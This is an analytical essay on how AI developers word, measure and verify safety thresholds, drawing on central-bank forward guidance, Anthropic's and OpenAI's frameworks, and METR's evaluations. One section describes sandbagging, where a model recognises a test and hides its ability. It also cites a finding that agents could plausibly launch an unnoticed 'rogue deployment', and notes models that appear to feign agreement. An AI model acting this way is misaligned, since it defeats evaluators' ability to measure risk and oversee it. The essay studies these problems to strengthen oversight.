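| Subject of the threshold | The pace of AI progress, or models that could replace the research staff | What a single model can do |
| Who decided | The company | The company |
| Main evidence | Forecasts for future models and the overall rate of progress | Internal tests of Astra and expert assessments |
| Outside evidence | METR's study of internal data, published five days earlier | The UK institute's tests, published three months later |
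| First public warning | 2 November, in a prospectus | 7 August, in a separate notice |
| Formal announcement | 10 November, in the next version of the prospectus | Shortly before the 3 September release, in a separate notice |
| What changed | More reports promised; no restriction required | Some internal work paused, security tightened and advanced functions restricted |

OpenAI's finding is much easier to check than Anthropic's. Another tester with access to Astra can test it on a new network. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the forecast behind its determination, and even METR, with unusual access, could only estimate the acceleration within a wide range. Unlike the central banks, neither company could read its result from a published figure.

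However, OpenAI's kind of threshold relies on testing one model, so it would miss some of what concerns Anthropic. Several models that each look manageable could together speed up research, and their developer might notice only afterwards. Anthropic admits this has already happened to it.

The consequences also differed. OpenAI interrupted internal work and withheld functions that some customers would have paid for. Anthropic declared its threshold met, but its policy attached no automatic restriction to that threshold. Neither company had to choose between a long halt and breaking its promise while a rival moved ahead, so how either would behave in that situation remains untested.

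## How to word a threshold so that its meaning is fixed in advance

Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold four times in less than two years, partly to bring the wording closer to what it had meant. Central banks used unemployment, which is far better measured, but investors still could not tell from the published threshold what would follow once unemployment reached it. Economists who later modelled such promises found that they are incomplete even when the threshold is an exact number.

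### What a number leaves open

Boneva, Harrison and Waldron (2015), in *Threshold-based forward guidance*, modelled an economy in which a slump has pushed the policy rate to its floor. The model has two main equations:

yₜ = E yₜ₊₁ − σ(rₜ − E πₜ₊₁) + gₜ

πₜ = β E πₜ₊₁ + κyₜ + uₜ

y is the gap between output and its sustainable level, π is inflation and r is the policy rate, all measured from their normal levels. E marks what people expect for the next quarter, g and u are shocks to demand and to costs, and the other Greek letters are fixed numbers. In the first equation, people spend more today if they expect a stronger economy or a lower interest rate after subtracting inflation. In the second, firms raise prices faster if they expect inflation or face strong demand. A promise to keep r low after the recovery raises expected output and inflation, which raises output now.

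Boneva and colleagues compared each kind of promise by its expected loss, the discounted sum of π² + λy², where λ is the weight on output. With the loss under an ideal binding plan set at 1, the loss was 4.1 with no promise, 4.0 with the best promise based on a date, 1.5 with the best inflation threshold, and 1.6 with the best output threshold.

A promise to keep rates low until a set date works badly because the date doesn't adjust to news. If the economy recovers quickly, the bank is stuck with rates that are too low, and if the slump deepens, the promise expires too soon. A threshold is reached earlier in the first case and later in the second, which also makes the promise easier to keep. In the model, the temptation to renege is the sum of the bank's possible gains from breaking its word, each weighted by its probability. With a date, much of that temptation comes from quick recoveries,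 when a threshold would already have released the bank. These results assume that people fully believe the promise.

For an AI developer, the choice between a date and a condition matters most for how a pause ends. A developer that promises to pause for six months will want to resume early if its safeguards are ready after two, and may resume on time even if they are not ready. A pause that lasts until the safeguards pass a stated test avoids both problems. But it could last for years, and the developer would then be increasingly tempted to break it.

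The second result is that the same threshold can be read in more than one way. Suppose the bank names an output gap of 1.75 percent as its threshold, and no further shocks are coming. Without a promise, it would first raise rates in quarter 4. If people expect the rise in quarter 5, output never reaches the threshold. If they expect it in quarter 6, they spend more at once, and output passes the threshold in quarters 3 and 4. If they expect it in quarter 7, output goes higher still. Each of these dates fits some reading of the announced threshold.

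Requiring also that output never pass the threshold while the promise lasts rules out quarters 6 and 7 but still allows any earlier quarter. Boneva and colleagues get a single answer, quarter 5, only by adding that the bank will wait as long as that condition permits. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced no such rule, which is one reason both had to issue new guidance as unemployment approached the threshold.

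AI frameworks have similar gaps, including in their deadlines. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start with the determination, so a slow determination postpones the deadline. A deadline that ran from the first day of internal use would be harder to postpone.

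A clear promise can also change very little. In the model, an inflation threshold set exactly at the bank's target had almost no effect, because the bank would have kept rates low until about then anyway. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies a similar test to if-then commitments, and considers them worth writing for dangers whose safeguards may be expensive or take long to prepare. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, Karnofsky argues, the developer should adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible.

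### Thresholds with a memory

With an unemployment threshold, the central bank does not have to make up later for inflation that falls short of the target while the promise is in force. Mendes and Murchison (2014), in *Should Forward Guidance Be Backward-Looking?*, used the Bank of Canada's main economic model to compare an unemployment threshold with one for the price level. Under the price-level threshold, the bank keeps its interest rate at the floor at least until consumer prices catch up with a path that starts 0.6 percent above them and rises by 2 percent a year.

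Inflation has to average about 2.3 percent to close that gap in two years. If it is only 1 percent in the first year, the gap grows to about 1.6 percent, and inflation then has to average about 2.8 percent to close it over the following two years. The shortfall therefore automatically makes the promise last longer.

Mendes and Murchison set both thresholds so that rates would first rise on the same date under either one if nothing unexpected happened, and then added random shocks. Compared with an ordinary policy rule, the price-level threshold reduced the average loss by 22 percent and the unemployment threshold by 8 percent. They regard these as best-case figures because the public would find a moving price path harder to understand than an unemployment rate, and because the bank would be tempted to renege once it had to let inflation run above target.

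Thresholds that count cumulative change are useful in AI frameworks because capabilities often grow in small steps, none of which looks alarming alone. Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The comparison is with analysed models rather than the last release, so several small improvements can together trigger a new analysis. But a system card counts as an analysis, so even a cursory one could reset the baseline.

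A framework could also require the developer to make up for lapses. If one round of tests finished three weeks late, the next might have to start three weeks early. But the further behind the developer fell, the more it would have to make up, and the more it would gain from dropping the promise. Mendes and Murchison found the same drawback in the price-level threshold.

The simulations also show why drafters should work out what each condition will do in practice. The unemployment threshold came with a limit on projected inflation, much like the Federal Reserve's. Unemployment alone ended the promise in 55.5 percent of cases, and both conditions together ended it in 16.1 percent. The inflation limit, which looked like a safeguard, ended it alone in the other 28.4 percent.

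Whether a threshold's conditions are joined by "and" or "or" matters as much as the conditions themselves. Suppose a developer has two independent tests, and each detects a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 percent of the time. A trigger that applies if the model fails either test catches 96 percent of dangerous models and 19 percent of harmless ones. If the model must fail both, the figures are 64 percent and 1 percent. "Or" is safer for starting an obligation and "and" is safer for ending one, though the Federal Reserve's 2020 guidance illustrates the risk that a promise with several conditions for release will last too long.

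### Which variable is closest to the harm

Karnofsky would set a capability threshold only where there is a plausible account of how the capability leads to large-scale harm. As a rough guide, he looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, if developers took no special precautions. The threshold has to use something that developers can observe early enough to act before such damage occurs.

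Any such stand-in is subject to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The best-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A stand-in can also become a worse measure of the danger without anyone trying to influence it, as unemployment became a worse measure of slack in 2013. AI developers face both problems, since they decide what to train their models to do and the technology changes quickly.

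Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest variable to count but the least directly tied to harm. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. A developer can estimate its total before training begins, and an outsider with access to its records can check it. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 10²⁵ model three years later with about 4 × 10²³ operations. It can also add capability without crossing the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers or by letting a model work for longer on each question. The threshold also covers large models that have no dangerous skill.

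A compute threshold therefore works best while developers make progress mainly by building bigger models, and worst when progress comes mostly from better methods. Boneva and colleagues found that the best choice of threshold for a central bank similarly depends on the source of economic shocks. When they made shocks to costs larger and longer-lasting relative to shocks to demand, the best inflation threshold fell by a third and began to outperform the output threshold.

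Test scores measure the danger more directly, and anyone with the test and the model can reproduce them. But the meaning of a score changes over time, because developers train on similar problems and models outgrow the tests. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, described METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as the experts had in their first two hours. Karnofsky adds that easy tests can rule out danger in weak models but cannot show that a stronger model is dangerous, which is the problem Anthropic had in biology.

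Most frameworks instead describe an ability in words. This keeps the threshold close to the harm, and a description goes out of date more slowly than a test. Its meaning can still shift, mainly through its words of degree and its point of comparison. Karnofsky quotes early wordings from three companies: "significantly enabling" a non-expert, "meaningfully improved assistance", and an ability that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. Google DeepMind compared its models with "other means" but did not specify as of what date.

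A threshold defined as an increase may never be crossed if its baseline has no fixed date. Suppose 2 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, each new generation of models adds 3 percentage points, and the threshold is an increase of 10 points. The fourth generation crosses the threshold if the baseline is 2021, because 14 percent of novices now succeed, but no generation ever crosses it if each is compared with the tools already on the market. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological and chemical threshold by naming the year 2021. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company also measures help with AI research against its own researchers' 2024 baseline.

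Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons defines ordinary words more precisely. It applies if a well-resourced team could use a model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world-leading experts. Footnotes explain that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that "a small number" could mean hundreds, for example, and that "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two readers could still disagree about whether a particular model meets the threshold, but they would at least be applying the same test.

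Measuring how much a model helps novices comes closest to testing the harm directly. Karnofsky suggests giving novices a safe task about as hard as making the real weapon, and comparing those who have the model's help with a control group without it. In an earlier test of this kind, the Nth Country Experiment, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to secret information. Such trials are slow, and they can miss changes outside the model that affect the harm. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders better, the same advice would lead to fewer real weapons, but a laboratory trial that supplied the materials would give the same result as before.

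Observed incidents are cases of actual harm or near misses. Painter suggests basing some triggers on incident reports or on how people use a model, because it is getting harder to show by testing that a model lacks an ability. This makes good sense for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, but with a pandemic the first incident may be the catastrophe. Incident counts are also easy to distort, because a developer that has to act after ten reports has a reason to search less hard for incidents.

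The best choice is probably a combination. Developers would use compute to select which models to examine and inexpensive tests to rule out the weak ones, and the trigger would be a described ability, backed by a trial. Incidents can then reveal dangers that the tests missed. Persuasion is a partial exception because it has a natural unit, the cost of changing one vote. Researchers already estimate this cost for advertising and canvassing, so a threshold could name the factor by which AI reduces it.

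### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The writer of a rule fixes most of its meaning in advance, whereas much of a standard's meaning depends on whoever judges the case. The speed limit is too high for an icy road, but under the standard the driver and the police may disagree about what was reasonable.

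Anthropic has moved from rules towards standards. Its policy now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, because Anthropic does not think it can yet specify the tests or safeguards in detail. It concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical forum post, made much the same complaint about the October 2024 version, saying that dropping predefined tests made the red lines "more implicit and ambiguous". One reader replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either. That is fair, but it mainly shows that the old rules were already partly standards.

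Some apparently strict rules depend on one undefined word. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a proposal by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance, and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a manager approves a month of automated experiments with one click, the company could claim to have complied and a critic could reasonably disagree.

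Precision matters less if a threshold is meant only to make a company work urgently on safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 essay by one of the people who devised these policies, explains that this was one original goal. A commitment need not be ironclad to achieve it, so long as falling short would be embarrassing. But outsiders can embarrass a company only if they can tell that it has fallen short, so the standard must still be fairly clear.

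One proposal is that developers honour the triggers they would have chosen for their if-then commitments several years ago, so that standards don't loosen as models improve. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its makers or to feign agreement with their aims. Models have since done things that at least resemble this. Under the proposal, developers should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what to do and the developers have done it.

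The proposal identifies a real problem, because people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But nobody signed those commitments, so people today would have to decide what they would have written back then, and they would probably choose whatever supported their present view. Old triggers can also be poor ones. If a 2012 trigger had required the Federal Reserve to raise rates at 6.5 percent unemployment, it would have forced a rise in 2014, when inflation was below target and the economy had plenty of slack. Using wordings that companies or researchers published at the time would be more workable. A developer that had passed one of these thresholds would have to either respond as written or explain publicly why the event no longer called for that response.

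The most useful compromise is to let a rule set the minimum and a standard add to it. The developer must act when the rule applies, even if it thinks the danger is small, and also when it has good reason to see a danger that the rule misses. Judgement can then make the commitment stricter but cannot relax it. However, an outdated rule will cause some unnecessary delays.

### A weak trigger and a stronger one

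Suppose a developer makes this commitment: "If a model significantly increases the ability of unskilled people to carry out serious cyberattacks, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release." The developer could avoid it in at least three ways without openly breaking it, even though it sounds firm.

- It could compare the model with those its rivals already sell, and find no significant increase.
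- It could run a few easy tests, call the results inconclusive and carry on, since the text sets no deadline and gives no rule for unclear evidence.
- It could give the model to all its staff and forty large customers, and call this a preview instead of a release.

The word "appropriate" would help the developer in any of these cases, because the developer could decide that its existing filters were enough. A stronger version, with illustrative figures, might read as follows.

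1. Before anyone outside the test team uses a new model, an outside tester will run a trial. Fifty people with basic programming skills but no security training will spend two weeks trying to break into ten simulated company networks, using the model with its safeguards off. Fifty similar people will try without any AI.
2. The model crosses the threshold if people in the first group break into at least two more networks, on average, than people in the second. It also crosses the threshold if the tester cannot rule this out within 60 days of the end of training.
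3. After a crossing, only the test team and staff who are building safeguards may use the model. This applies to employees, partners and customers alike.
4. The restriction ends when a second outside team has spent 500 hours on the protected model without getting it to complete any of ten listed attacks, and an auditor has confirmed that the weights are secure. It does not end merely because time has passed.
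5. The developer will apply the same restriction if it has good reason to believe that a model is equally dangerous in a way the trial does not cover. It may not use this clause to lift a restriction.

The control group without AI keeps the comparison fixed, and if evidence is missing or unclear at the deadline, the threshold is treated as crossed. The third clause no longer depends on what counts as a release. The fourth states both when the commitment applies and how it ends, which Boneva and colleagues found necessary for central banks.

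A trial like this is expensive, and it could hold up a harmless model for weeks. It resembles what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest test a developer could in principle run within about a year. If a model does well on one, no practical test could still show that it is safe, so the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous ability. Limit evals also make cheaper tests more useful. A developer could skip the trial for any model that failed an easier test, provided it could argue that every model able to pass the trial would also pass the easier test.

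The stronger version still has weaknesses. It covers only unskilled attackers, so it could miss a model that mainly helps a state's experts. The tester would have to keep the simulated networks secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their models to do badly on them. A company that updates one model every week could also avoid a new trial by claiming that it never has a "new model". The text could close that gap by requiring another trial whenever the updates since the last trial add up to a stated gain in general capability.

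## How to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

A trigger takes effect only when someone decides that a model has met it, however precisely the developer has worded it. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could rely on national statistics agencies to measure unemployment. These agencies publish the figures every month, on dates they announce in advance, and have no say over interest rates. They also publish an estimate of the sampling error. The people who answer their surveys have little reason to misreport whether they have a job in order to influence the central bank.

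An AI developer usually tests its own model and chooses most of the tests. It knows the model better than anyone else, so an outsider working alone might not get a more accurate answer. But several common testing errors make a model look weaker than it is, and a developer has little incentive to look for them if a high score would oblige it to pay for safeguards or delay release.

### Tests that do not bring out a model's full ability

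A model may fail a task because the tester worded the request badly, left out a useful tool or stopped the model too soon. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic's first policy set the effort for elicitation at 1 percent of compute. According to the policy's changelog, the company replaced that figure in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. This is a better standard in principle, because attackers will not stop at 1 percent, but it depends on a guess about how hard they will try.

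Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI companies run their models with vastly more computing power than outsiders can afford. If so, an outsider's test may greatly understate what the same model does inside the company.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have to recognise that it was being tested and have a reason to hide its ability. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. Testers can no longer assume that a model's results reflect its full ability, although this does not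 show that any model has hidden its abilities in a test.

Testers can look for signs that a test understates a model's ability. They can read the model's written reasoning, as Anthropic allowed METR to do with Claude Mythos 5.1, or check whether the model does oddly badly on tasks that look dangerous compared with harmless ones of similar difficulty. Repeating the same test averages out luck but otherwise helps little, because every repeat will understate the model's ability if the elicitation is poor or the model is holding back.

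### Tests that models have outgrown

In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 thirty-eight of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not set an upper bound from the tasks alone. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

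Other tests have become too easy just as quickly. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had effectively solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Adding longer tasks is slow because people normally have to do them first to provide a comparison.

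METR released new results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and also concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which are much longer and some of which require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

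Developers can train a model most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training one to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A test made up of checkable tasks could therefore overstate how close a model is to replacing researchers.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those based on data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted the benchmark figures from a different index, but the gap is very large. A developer can overestimate a model's research ability while underestimating a dangerous ability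 that its tests did not bring out.

### Evidence that arrives after the change

METR wrote down its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November. By then it had finished a much deeper study of Anthropic and referred readers to that instead. METR also has limited staff, and it warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

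The measures can also lag. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's account of the index it uses to track progress, notes that the index's slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to the next one. It adds that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on the company's research as "in line with current trends" and reported that METR had reached the same conclusion in outside tests. Two months later, with far more internal data, METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. Both findings can be true, because a model can follow a trend that has already steepened. But a reader of the *System Card* would probably not have guessed that the company was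 close to its threshold.

Outsiders can learn something from released models. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. But Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimated speedup for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

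Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports appear every three to six months and may describe models as they stood 30 days before publication. A model that enters internal use the day after that cut-off could therefore stay out of the reports for about seven months.

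### Who has to prove what

Test results often don't show that a model is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. A framework therefore needs a burden of proof to determine what the developer does when the evidence is inconclusive. It can require the developer to act only once a crossing has been shown, or to act unless the developer can rule one out. This choice matters a great deal when a result is near the threshold. For example, METR's figure for one of Anthropic's indicators was 1.97 against a threshold of 2, which did not show a crossing but could not rule one out.

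Developers have sometimes accepted the stricter burden of proof. In 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI added protections to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added them to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could neither prove that these models were dangerous nor rule it out. All three still released their models, so their caution required a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would have.

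Anthropic's current wording on automated research is less strict. The company will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so doubt alone is not enough. But Anthropic can make that determination before it observes the acceleration in its results, because the conditions include progress it expects.

A false alarm costs the developer money and inconveniences its users. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to ignore the threshold. A missed crossing can be much worse, because nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an attack.

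The right burden of proof depends on the size of both costs. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not it turns out to be necessary, and would prevent harm of H if the model has crossed the threshold. If p is the probability of a crossing, the precaution is worth taking when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

The table uses invented figures, with H at $1 billion. The last column shows a case in which other people would suffer most of the harm and the developer counts only a tenth of it.

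| Precaution | Lowest probability that justifies it, counting all the harm | The same, counting a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards, costing $50 million | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| A pause, costing $400 million | 40 percent | None |

The less burdensome the response, the less evidence a developer should need before acting, so one framework can reasonably require less evidence for filters than for pauses. The last column shows why it matters who makes the decision, since a developer could estimate the probability honestly, weigh its own losses correctly and still never pause.

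### Where to set an early-warning level

Tests are inaccurate and models improve between them, so a developer that waits for a score at the threshold will often act too late. An early-warning level set below the threshold leaves a margin for both problems.

Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale of capability. The test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the developer's models improve by 5 points a month, and it tests them every three months. A model could gain 15 points before the next test. For 95 percent confidence in one direction, the allowance for test error is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.4 points. The developer should therefore act when a model scores about

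100 − 15 − 16.4 = 68.6.

A model whose true level is 85 will reach the threshold of 100 just as the next test falls due, and it has only about a 5 percent chance of scoring below 68.6 today. A developer that wanted 95 percent confidence that a model had already crossed the threshold would instead wait for a score of 116.4. At 5 points a month, the gap between these two standards of proof is more than nine months of progress.

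| Change to the example | Score at which to act |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6 |
| Test every month | 78.6 |
| Test every six months | 53.6 |
| Models improve twice as fast | 53.6 |
| Average four independent tests each time | 76.8 |
| Tests understate ability by 10 points | 58.6 |
| Safeguards take two months to install | 58.6 |

The drawback of this caution is acting early. A model whose true level is 68.6 is still more than six months from the threshold, so a full pause at that point would usually be excessive. An early-warning level works better if it leads to smaller steps, such as harder tests and an early start on the safeguards. Google DeepMind's tracked levels serve roughly this purpose. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures "may be sensible" for automated research, although the company removed one of its own lower thresholds in February.

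Real tests can be much less accurate than the one in the example. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the effect of METR's task times coming from people who were unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37. Newsroom America reports that horizons double every four months in METR's original plot. At that rate, an error of this size would move the date of a crossing by almost five months.

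The estimated doubling time was far more reliable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A threshold based on the pace of progress is therefore less exposed to this error than one based on a fixed horizon. The estimated pace could still be biased if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

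The example also assumes that progress is steady along the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin defined as a multiple of task length would give far less warning in the 2-to-30-minute range.

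### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In 2023, Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) was still only a sixth of the dangerous level. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements made to a model following its main training. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore quadruple its effective compute before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

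In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities, because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to specify the right buffer size. It kept the fourfold rule but extended the three-month limit to six months. Anthropic said that under the shorter schedule its teams had to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

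The argument about the schedule has some merit. In the example, testing every six months with half the random error gives an action level of 61.8, which is lower than the original 68.6, so the greater accuracy does not fully make up for the longer gap between tests. But if the hurried tests also understated ability by 10 points, and the extra time removed that bias, the slower schedule would be better, with an action level of 61.8 against 58.6.

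The argument about the buffer is weaker, because uncertainty about the right margin is normally a reason to choose a generous one. Outsiders also cannot check an informal estimate. With the sixfold figure in place, Anthropic could identify and admit that some of its tests had not left the required margin.

A limit based on growth has the advantage of adjusting to the pace of progress, which a limit based on the calendar does not do. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of an ordinary year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At double that pace it takes less than four, so the next test comes sooner. If improvements after training ever reached the doubled pace, they would produce a threefold gain in three months and a ninefold gain in six, and the ninefold gain would exceed what the old buffer allowed for.

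### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably during 2026, and its freedom to publish varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | What it could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, 1 September | The model for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Review and edit it |
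| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Study of research acceleration, 5 November | Extensive internal data, including forecasts, and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic had the power to edit or veto, but it does not seem to have used it to change METR's conclusions in the October case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes. Readers can be fairly confident of this because METR disclosed the terms, and an evaluator that could not disclose them would be much harder to trust.

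*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This funding model protects it from the usual conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client, but companies can still withdraw the access it depends on.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely in November, but not most of the evidence behind them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the continued acceleration. That AI is the main cause is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold, so the public has to take METR's word for an important part of the finding. Anthropic could publish the redacted evidence after a delay, when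 it would be less useful to competitors. The Federal Reserve similarly releases full transcripts of its meetings after about five years.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Under the company's policy, an outsider who formally reviews a Risk Report sees an almost complete version and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer must not disclose confidential information but may publish criticism of the report or of Anthropic's conduct.

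More access will not settle every dispute. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers have no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but an AI evaluator often has to invent the standard while applying it. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence, so that other researchers can debate the methods as well as the verdict.

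### Public measures of AI-led research

Outsiders would need less special access if developers regularly published useful figures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures and gave the company's own current figures for them:

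- how much AI research and development AI itself performs;
- how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents and intervene in them;
- how the company divides its computing power among different uses.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's metrics. Measuring AI's share of the work is meant to show when AI moves from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing what to study. Oversight matters because one agent may hand out dozens of tasks to others. Anthropic included computing power partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify.

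In March, academic researchers had proposed a broader set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). They suggested tracking the share of research spending that goes on capital, which should rise as computers replace staff, and whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A company could report a modest share of AI-led research and still have a serious problem if nearly all of that research made models more powerful.

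None of these figures would show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a large share of AI-led work does not prove that progress has doubled. They would be most useful as early warnings of crossing the automated research threshold, if their definitions stayed the same between releases. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. If those evaluators also compiled them from the company's records and published them on fixed dates, the company would find it much harder to delay an unfavorable figure or redefine it just before it reached a threshold.

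## Promises that depend on rivals, and red lines for everyone

The comparison between AI developers and central banks is weakest on competition. When the Federal Reserve promised to keep rates near zero, it had no rival that could take over the dollar. One central bank can make another's promise harder to keep, as the European Central Bank did to the Swiss National Bank in 2015, but it can't replace the other. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers and staff to companies that carry on, and give them a lasting lead. If those companies are also less careful, even a developer that sincerely wants to reduce risk has a reason to break its promise.

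### The argument against pausing alone

This problem was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its general promise to pause. The argument has four steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses alone, less careful developers take the lead.
3. A promise to pause alone is therefore unwise.
4. Outsiders can see this too, so they will not believe the promise.

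The first three steps appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, comes close to the fourth in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he writes that no leading company will slow down much on its own because of such a policy.

The first step is true, but how much follows from it depends on the type of danger. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. The total risk is then about 9.6 percent a year. If one developer stops, the total falls to 7.8 percent, so a single developer's pause removes almost a fifth of the risk. With misuse, by contrast, if five equally capable models would all help a terrorist, withdrawing one leaves four, and the risk hardly changes. An argument from marginal risk is therefore much stronger for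 misuse than for accidents inside a company.

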